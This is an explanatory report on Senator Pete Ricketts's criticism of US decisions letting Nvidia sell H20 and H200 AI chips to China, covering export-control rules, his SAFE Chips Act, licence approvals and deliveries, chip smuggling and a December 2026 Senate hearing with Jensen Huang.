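# Pete Ricketts's criticism of Nvidia H20 and H200 chip sales to China

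## The decisions to let Nvidia sell H20 and H200 chips to China

Pete Ricketts is a Republican senator from Nebraska who wants to keep advanced American AI chips out of China. He chairs the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia and sits on the Banking Committee, which handles export-control law in the Senate.

Ricketts criticized two decisions by the Trump administration. In the summer of 2025, it let Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, resume selling China the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier American limits. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. Both loosened restrictions that began in 2022 under President Biden, whose officials feared that such chips would help China's armed forces and shrink the American lead in AI.

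### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that AI chips use to do arithmetic. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through it and keeps adjusting the weights, usually on thousands of chips at once. Training depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. Running the finished model to answer someone's question is called inference. To write a reply, a chip has to reread the weights from its memory for each new fragment of a word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The capacity to do training or inference is called compute.

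American regulators measure a chip's arithmetic speed by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, and the B200 represents Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

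| Chip | Processing performance (TPP) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
| Blackwell (B200) | about 36,000 | 180–192 GB | about 8 TB per second |
| H20s needed to equal one H200 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The H200 is good at both training and inference, whereas the H20 is respectable at inference but poor at training. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion word fragments takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment. Ten thousand H200s working at 40% of their peak speed would finish in about 18 days, while ten thousand H20s at the same 40% would need about 123. The two chips are nearly equal in inference. Stored at one byte per weight, the model fills 70 gigabytes, which an H200 can read through at most 69 times a second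 and an H20 57 times. When a server answers many users at once, it gets more out of each reading, and arithmetic speed starts to matter again.

### How licensing works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies American export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without government permission. A company that wants to ship a listed chip to China applies to BIS for a licence. BIS reviews the application together with other agencies and can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

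Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it, while under "case-by-case" review they have no default answer. Every sale needs a licence under either policy, but few companies apply when they expect a refusal.

From late 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export most data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 or more to China. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368. The performance thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, which Nvidia left high.

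### The H20: blocked in April 2025, allowed again in July

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly, without publishing a new rule, that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips pass data to one another). Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and commitments it could no longer use. No licences followed, so the requirement amounted to a ban.

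The effective ban on H20 sales to China lasted three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the chip there again and that the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. Officials began issuing them in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

Nvidia sold few H20 chips to China even after the administration allowed exports again, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 came to about $50 million, a tiny amount for a company of Nvidia's size. But the administration had closed and reopened a large export market within four months without a vote in Congress. The SAFE Chips Act, which Ricketts introduced in December 2025, would take away that freedom to act.

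### The H200: announced in December 2025, formalised in January 2026

On 8 December 2025, four days after Ricketts introduced the bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not its Blackwell chips, to approved customers in China. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the offer also covered AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, and came with a 25% fee for the US government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the regulation through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule in force since 15 January 2026. The rule moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, AMD's chip is just below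 them, and the B200 exceeds both. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, argued in the bureau's press release that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology.

The exporter has to certify a good deal before BIS will consider an application on these terms:

- American customers come first. The sale must not delay any order for use in the United States, nor take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
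- Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount that the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States, counting from the chip's launch.
- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and no military user or listed company will get remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must name the intended remote users in China and seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.
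- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests every shipment there, though it may test a sample.

The cap is looser than it sounds because BIS counts all American shipments since the chip's launch. A chip that has sold well in the United States for two years therefore gets a large allowance. If a million H200s had been shipped there, half a million could be sold to China. The laboratory test is the strongest condition because someone with no stake in the sale must examine the chips, but it can only confirm that they are H200s. Tracking what happens to them afterwards depends largely on information that the exporter collects from its Chinese customer. BIS has promised to check the "relevant elements" of the certifications routinely, using methods it chooses itself.

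The rule also in effect requires the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from anywhere outside the United States still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring it to the United States for testing before shipping it to China. The government collects its share through a new 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the tariff as applying to semiconductors at the same performance thresholds as the rule.

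### Approvals

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the kind of licensing records that the government rarely makes public. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS granted the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, for both Nvidia and AMD chips.

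In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Reuters named some of the buyers: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the total.

The records show approvals, which people on both sides of the dispute easily confuse with deliveries. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list, but that figure is a share of approvals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), from an automated local news site, dates the BIS summary to 11 May 2026, before anyone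 had reported a delivery. The records are good evidence of what Washington was willing to allow, but they don't show what reached China in the following six months.

### Deliveries

Kessler made the first official statement on shipments on 14 July 2026, when he told Mast's committee that "very few" H200s and equivalents had shipped under the licences, a quantity he called trivial. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's answer covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

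By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and must also approve each purchase. In August it let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent each receive roughly 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each buyer's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those kept in Hong Kong.

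By early November the stock in Hong Kong had grown to about 600,000 H200s, all waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* (2026). Several large internet companies had by then obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had gone in through intermediaries. H200s were so scarce on the mainland that a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

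On 17 November, Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips in the quarter ending 25 October, about 2% of the company's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. The chips were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia had since stopped shipping them and that its forecast included no more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

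These figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold for the $2.4 billion. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, it would have sold 80,000 to 96,000. That is no longer a trivial number, and press reports suggest it is probably more than the mainland had received, but it is far short of 600,000. Nvidia may still have owned most of the Hong Kong stock, which would keep it out of the sales figures, or the anonymous estimate may be too high. Tens of thousands of licensed H200s had probably reached mainland China by late 2026, compared with approvals for nearly 880,000 chips.

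Nvidia also offers Chinese customers a weaker card, the RTX Pro 5500, that complies with the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia fills those orders, it will earn far more from them than it has from licensed H200s.

### The rules in December 2026

The January rule still governs direct sales of the H200. The Commerce Department confirmed this when Mast published the records. Blackwell chips remain barred from direct export to China.

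In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it treats chips outside China. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new interim rule as a way to stop these rentals from getting round the limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

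According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute is significant if its combined total processing performance (TPP) is above 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H200s or 333 B200s, which is a small installation by current standards. Operators cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the work among linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

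BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that they would be diverted to forbidden buyers. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption. The same rule tightened checks on chip factories and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from Biden's last days in office that the Trump administration had never enforced.

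US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. The H200s stored there have therefore already made the journey that a US licence covers, but Beijing has not given permission for them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also extended its controls on listed companies to their affiliates in September 2025, but suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027.

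## What Ricketts said and what he proposed

In April 2025 Ricketts argued that American chip controls were too strict, at least for countries other than China. He and six other Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing scheme. The rule put 18 countries in a top tier, China in the bottom tier, and most of the world in a middle tier with caps on how many American chips each country could buy. The senators expected middle-tier buyers to turn to cheap Chinese substitutes or build their own technology, which American export controls could not reach. They did not object to the treatment of China, and wrote that countries in the bottom tier were "already rightly restricted". *Tuberville, Ricketts Fight for American Technology Dominance*, from the Office of Senator Tommy Tuberville, includes the full letter.

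On 7 May, when the administration announced that it would rescind the rule, Ricketts said he was "pleased" and wanted a replacement that "promotes partnership with our friends and allies" (*Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration’s Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). After Trump's trip to the Middle East that month, Ricketts and four other Republican senators signed a second letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts as *Ricketts, Colleagues Call for a Stable Regulatory Environment*. They wrote that the United States should limit China's opportunities to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, while American companies compete freely elsewhere, and called both goals "important". They wanted security checks on technology designed to train frontier models and wanted other American technology to "flow freely".

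By that test, the H200 should be controlled because it is a strong training chip. The H20 is harder to classify because it is better suited to running finished models. But the senators were mainly discussing sales to friendly countries, so the letter does not show what Ricketts thought of selling either chip to China. According to his office's *Ricketts at AI+ Expo*, he made a similar case for spreading American technology at a Washington conference, where he opposed rules that keep other countries from adopting it.

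Ricketts does not appear to have commented publicly on the July 2025 decision to reopen H20 sales, the government's revenue share or the H200 approval that December.

Before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2025, Trump said that Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips would be part of the talks, and many in Washington feared a concession. He made none. On 6 November, Ricketts and seven other Republican senators, including Tom Cotton and Lindsey Graham, praised Trump's "foresight and wisdom" in a letter for withholding the most advanced American chips from China, as Nellis reported for Reuters.

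### The SAFE Chips Act

Ricketts then tried to write the limits into law. On 2 December 2025 he chaired a subcommittee hearing on competition with China in AI. He argued that American companies make the best AI chips and that "denying Beijing access to these chips is therefore essential", according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. At the hearing, Chris Coons of Delaware, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, announced the bill that he and Ricketts introduced on 4 December.

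The bill's full name is the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act. Its other original sponsors were Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim, making three sponsors from each party. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) is short and would add one section to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary would have to require a licence for any advanced chip going to a "foreign adversary country" and refuse every application. Officials would lose the discretion they have under both case-by-case review and a presumption of denial. The ban would also cover companies anywhere in the world if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in such a country, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having Nvidia deliver chips to its own data centre in Malaysia. It could still rent compute from a Malaysian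 company's data centre, because the bill covers movements of chips and has no provision on remote access.

The SAFE Chips Act sets no end date for its licence denials, although the press release *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, makes them sound temporary by describing them as lasting "not less than 30 months". After 30 months the secretary could change the technical definition of an advanced chip to allow more chips through, but would still have to refuse licences for any chip that met the new definition. If Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the definition could first have changed in June 2028, while Trump was still in office. If Congress passed it at the end of 2026, the definition could not change until mid-2029, after his term.

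The adversaries in the bill are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill also names Hong Kong and Macau, so it would block new licences for shipments to Hong Kong, where Nvidia's H200s were piling up in late 2026.

The definition of advanced chips covers products that already fall under the main American control categories for AI chips and the computers containing them, as well as anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It also covers any chip that reaches one of six numerical limits. Two of these limits use performance density, which is roughly a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as ordinary gaming cards, are exempt.

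After 30 months, the secretary could change the definition only with a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, a panel of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The secretary would also have to publish the change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and brief the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees at least 30 days earlier. The briefing would have to cover the effect on leading Chinese AI companies and on China's military and cyber capabilities, and explain how the United States would keep its advantage in computing power. Congress would receive a written justification but could not veto the change.

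### Which chips the bill would block

The table sets the bill's six limits against Nvidia's specifications. A chip needs to reach only one of them to count as advanced.

| Measure | Limit in the bill | H20 | H200 | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,800 | 2,368 | 15,832 | about 36,000 |
| TPP, if density is at least 1.6 | 2,400 | 2,368 | 15,832 | about 36,000 |
| Density, if TPP is at least 1,600 | 3.2 | 2.9 | about 19 | about 22 |
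| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,100 | 4,000 | 4,800 | about 8,000 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Memory and interconnect combined (GB per second) | 5,000 | 4,900 | 5,700 | about 9,800 |

The B200 exceeds all six limits, the H200 exceeds all but one, and the H20 stays just below all of them. The H20's TPP is low because Nvidia designed the chip around the earlier limits. But the memory limit is new, and setting it at 4,100, when the H20 has 4,000, looks like a deliberate choice to allow the H20.

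The thin margin leaves some doubt because the bill does not define interconnect bandwidth. If officials added the H20's ordinary connection to its server, roughly 128 gigabytes per second, the total would rise to 5,028 and exceed the limit. They might also decide that the H20 is "substantially similar" to a controlled chip. Neither reading fits the press release from Ricketts's office, which defined advanced chips as those "more powerful than those currently licensed" for the four countries.

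The bill therefore left the administration free to keep licensing H20 sales or to stop them. Ricketts may have thought the H20 too weak to be worth opposing, or he may have wanted a bill that Republicans could support without rebuking Trump. But he also said that writing Trump's current limits into law "secures this goal", referring to the goal of denying Beijing the best AI chips. Taken at face value, his statement means he thought limits that allowed H20 sales were good enough. There is little evidence that he opposed selling the H20, though the bill makes clear that he opposed selling the H200.

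### Trump's reversal and the bill's fate

The release described the bill as codifying the administration's own policy, and Cotton made the same point. Four days later, on 8 December, Trump approved H200 sales, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. The bill would then have overturned his policy instead of preserving it.

The bill still barred the H200 because its sponsors had used fixed numbers. If the text had followed the press release and banned only chips stronger than those "currently licensed", the first H200 licence would have raised the ceiling to the H200. Coons and Shaheen joined other Democrats in a statement on Trump's decision the same day, *Bennet, Shaheen, Coons, National Security Democrats Statement on President Trump’s Decision* (2025), from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet. Because it was a statement by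 Democrats, we can't infer Ricketts's view from the absence of his name.

The Senate sent the bill to the Banking Committee, where it seems to have stalled. The *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists that referral as the latest action and shows no recorded vote, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3374* shows no companion bill in the House. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

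Ricketts was still promoting it half a year after the H200 approval, in a June 2026 appearance on Fox Business, according to his office's *Ricketts Highlights Efforts to Pass Year-round E15, Combat Communist China* (2026). He paired it with his MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill on chipmaking equipment. *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (2026), also from his office, describes the bill's aim as stopping adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment, which they cannot build themselves, from the United States or its partners.

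The SAFE Chips Act would stop China from buying finished American chips, while the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to produce its own. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had told Ricketts's subcommittee the previous December that chipmaking equipment was the biggest challenge in sustaining the controls, since China can design decent chips but cannot manufacture them well. By the summer, Ricketts seems to have given equipment at least equal weight. In his weekly column, *Securing Our Nation for the Next 250 Years* (2026), he offered the MATCH Act as his answer to Chinese leadership in AI and mentioned neither Nvidia nor the H200.

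### Huang's resignation and return

Ricketts argued that denying China access to the best American AI chips is essential to national security. In December 2025, he and Democratic Senator Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would require the Commerce Department to deny licenses for 30 months for exports to China of chips more advanced than those already allowed. Days later, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, to approved customers in China.

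The same day Ricketts wrote on X that Huang's conduct "does not support reinstatement", citing his own experience on the board of a public company. He added that the decision did not excuse Huang from testifying or Nvidia from answering for "unaccounted-for chips". On Fox News on 29 November he said that Huang had "no credibility" and that Nvidia should have fired him. *GOP senator set to grill Nvidia CEO* (Mollman, 2026) also quotes his reason, which was that Huang had been "one of the people saying that there was not a smuggling problem".

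Several other Republican senators objected to the reinstatement. Trump said government officials felt Huang had been "exonerated", and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But the Justice and Commerce departments were still investigating whether companies that bought Nvidia chips had illegally sent them on to China.

### Smuggling and diversion

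Diversion means getting controlled chips to a prohibited buyer, either by smuggling them directly into China or by having a company in a third country buy them lawfully and pass them on. Nobody knows how many chips have been diverted. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, according to a congressional letter from the Office of Representative Amo. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor problem or a major source of Chinese compute.

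Prosecutions provide firmer, though partial, figures. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that had exported at least $160 million of H200s and H100s, an earlier model of the same generation. In March 2026 it announced a $2.5 billion case. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, said in *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026) that it would be the biggest export-control violation in American history. If prosecutors prove the allegations, this scheme alone was about as large as the $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia reported selling to China in the quarter to October 2026.

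Jensen Huang had long played down the problem, arguing that the systems containing the chips are too large to move unnoticed. In late November, Bloomberg reported that companies at a Shanghai data-centre site with links to Alice Huang had obtained Blackwell technology. The report did not establish how the equipment got there.

### The hearing of 3 December 2026

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House lawmakers questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. The hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions concerned national security and the government's role, not Huang's private life (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, ed. Hendrix, 2026).

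Ricketts concentrated on Megaspeed. He said it was an official Nvidia cloud partner and that Nvidia had reportedly sold it and its affiliates billions of dollars' worth of chips. He asked whether Huang had known that others suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips. "I believe so," Huang replied, and said Nvidia had visited the company's sites when it learned of the issues. Ricketts cut in as Huang was saying that Nvidia had still found no evidence.

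Ricketts then went through Huang's earlier assurances. In May 2025, while Megaspeed was under investigation, Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He had later called data centres that use smuggled chips a "dead end", and had personally told committee members that smuggling was not an issue. Ricketts said Huang had not acknowledged the reports until that Monday. "I don't believe a single word that you say," he told Huang (Bahney, 2026, *GOP Senator Flat Out Tells Jensen Huang 'I Don't Believe a Word'*). He warned that Huang's conduct put pension savings at risk and undermined the spread of the American AI stack, which he said both men wanted. He also warned that suspected diversion threatened American troops.

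Ricketts also wanted the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors and ask what they had known about Huang's relationships, his departure and his return. When Ricketts asked Huang whether he had misled the board, Huang said that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the directors or to Nvidia, and that the directors had not asked him directly until recently (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

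Huang conceded to the chairman, Tim Scott, that he did believe, "regretfully", that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. The company had created new compliance posts and developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help check where chips are, though he admitted that not every customer or country would accept it.

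This concession confirms part of Ricketts's attack. Huang's past assurances were wrong, or at least far too confident, but neither the hearing nor the Justice Department has produced public evidence that he knew they were wrong.

In the published accounts of the exchange, Ricketts did not bring up licensed sales of the H20 or H200. Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, pressed Huang on selling chips to China. He answered that American companies should be free to compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government permits it. Britt called that "totally unacceptable".

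Licensed sales and diversion need different remedies. Smuggling a controlled chip into China is already illegal, so the SAFE Chips Act would do little more to prevent it, and the bill doesn't fund inspectors or require tracking. Smuggling also doesn't by itself show that the government was wrong to license the H200. But the January 2026 rule depends heavily on what exporters find out and certify about their Chinese customers. If Nvidia could not tell what was happening to chips at one of its cloud partners, its certifications about buyers in China are less reliable.

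### Other chip bills

Some other bills before Congress deal with diversion more directly. The Chip Security Act, which Cotton leads in the Senate, would make exporters fit advanced chips with safeguards such as location tracking. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast, would write into law Trump's ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* (2026). Ricketts's position on both bills is unclear.

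Ricketts was also not among the six original sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), although Cotton, McCormick and Coons were. That bill would require exporters to certify that American buyers have priority for advanced chips. The Commerce Department has since put a similar condition into its H200 rule. The only chip bills that Ricketts clearly backs are his own, the SAFE Chips Act and the MATCH Act.

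New limits could still pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress wants to finish before the end of 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, has called for the bill to include tougher chip restrictions. The Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

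## The argument that the chips strengthen China's military and AI

Ricketts argued for denying China advanced chips in the press release that introduced the SAFE Chips Act. He said the United States leads China in AI "due in large part to our dominance of global compute power". Compute depends on advanced chips, and American companies make the best ones. His office added that China cannot make enough good chips to compete, so it relies on smuggling and legal imports. China also pursues Military-Civil Fusion, a policy of making civilian technology and companies serve the armed forces. Chips sold to a Chinese internet company could therefore strengthen both China's AI industry and its military, and Ricketts concluded that the United States should refuse to sell them.

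The claims about AI and the claims about the military need separate evidence, because American chips could help Chinese companies catch up in AI even if the army never used them. A few thousand chips could also help the army without affecting the wider AI race.

### How much compute matters

China has most of what it needs to lead in AI apart from chips. Coons said at the December 2025 hearing that China led in talent and energy while the United States still led in advanced chips, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*. McGuire went further in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything except computing power. He also noted that the compute needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer needs nearly 18 times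 as much after two years, so a country whose supply of chips grows slowly falls behind.

Chinese developers say much the same. DeepSeek, one of the best known, has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint. An Anthropic official who testified at Ricketts's hearing called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips, but DeepSeek has no such reason to exaggerate the value of American controls.

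Chinese developers have more compute than Chinese factories supply. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and they train their own models on answers collected from American models, a shortcut called distillation.

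American companies' lead over Chinese ones is therefore smaller in usable compute than in chip production. Distillation helps Chinese developers improve their models without matching American compute. Neither point refutes Ricketts's argument, because compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once.

### What China can make

Ricketts's claim about Chinese production has strong support. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined processing performance of 880,000 H100s, the H200's predecessor. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's by that measure. In December 2025, McGuire predicted about the same share, using assumptions he chose to favour Huawei. Feith cited a lower estimate, of 1% to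 2% of American output.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

Memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they used all their advanced capacity for them. Huawei could therefore expand quickly if it had enough memory, but for now it doesn't. Half of its 2026 chips probably use a slower kind. Many of the rest depend on South Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone,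 Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

These forecasts deserve some caution. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Epoch AI now puts the number at 800,000, many of them with foreign parts. Still, even at the top of Epoch AI's range for 2026, Huawei's compute would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

### Moolenaar's case against the H20

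Ricketts's bill left room for H20 sales, but John Moolenaar opposed them. On 18 July 2025, four days after Nvidia announced that it would resume the sales, he wrote to Lutnick that people were judging the H20 against better American chips when they should compare it with what Chinese buyers could get at home in large numbers. He argued that the H20 "far surpasses China's indigenous capability" (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

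Moolenaar said that H20s had enabled DeepSeek to develop R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. Tencent had reportedly used them to train another large model, probably on a cluster big enough to count as a supercomputer under American rules, which takes only about 4,550 H20s. He also worried that China would use the chips to develop models, give them away and make them the world's standard.

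Moolenaar's comparison was right about memory bandwidth but wrong about processing performance. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had more than five times the H20's processing performance on paper. The H20 had about 25% more memory bandwidth, which helps with inference. Moolenaar could reply that the 910C hardly counted as Chinese, because Huawei had relied on processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

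Huawei's chips have since improved further relative to the H20. Tom's Hardware reports that one version of the Ascend 950 has an estimated 2.8 times the H20's performance, though less than half its memory bandwidth. A second version matches the H20's bandwidth, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of those in 2026. The H20 would still give China useful capacity for running models, but the case for withholding it is weaker than it was in July 2025.

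In August 2025 Moolenaar proposed letting China buy chips slightly better than those it could mass-produce, while capping its total compute at 10% of America's (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, 2025). The limit on chip performance would rise as Chinese chips improved, whereas Ricketts's bill would freeze it for at least 30 months.

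Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick again in December, after Trump approved H200 sales to China partly because of Huawei's progress. Huawei had built a server that outperformed Nvidia's, but it needed more than five times as many chips. Moolenaar argued in the letter that a country's total compute was the "single most decisive factor" and that China remained far behind (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

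### How much the approved H200s would add

To compare the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved with China's own output, assume that:

- all of them are H200s, although some are AMD chips of similar strength;
- one H200 counts as one H100, because the two have the same arithmetic speed;
- all of them arrive within a year;
- Huawei's 2026 production stands for all Chinese production.

The approved chips would then equal 880,000 H100s, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, and would double China's supply of new compute that year. The table applies the same method to other quantities.

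| H200s delivered in a year | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 (roughly what Nvidia's reported quarterly sales imply) | 10% | 0.4% |
| 600,000 (the reported stock in Hong Kong) | 68% | 2.6% |
| 880,000 (approved) | 100% | 3.8% |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 386% | 15% |

Including other Chinese chipmakers would lower the shares in the middle column. McGuire estimated that Cambricon, a smaller company, might add 12% to Huawei's total, which would bring the increase from the approved H200s down to 89%. Using actual performance instead of specifications would make the increase larger. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest 80%. If all of Huawei's chips fall short of their specifications by the same proportion, the approved H200s would add 133% to Huawei's total.

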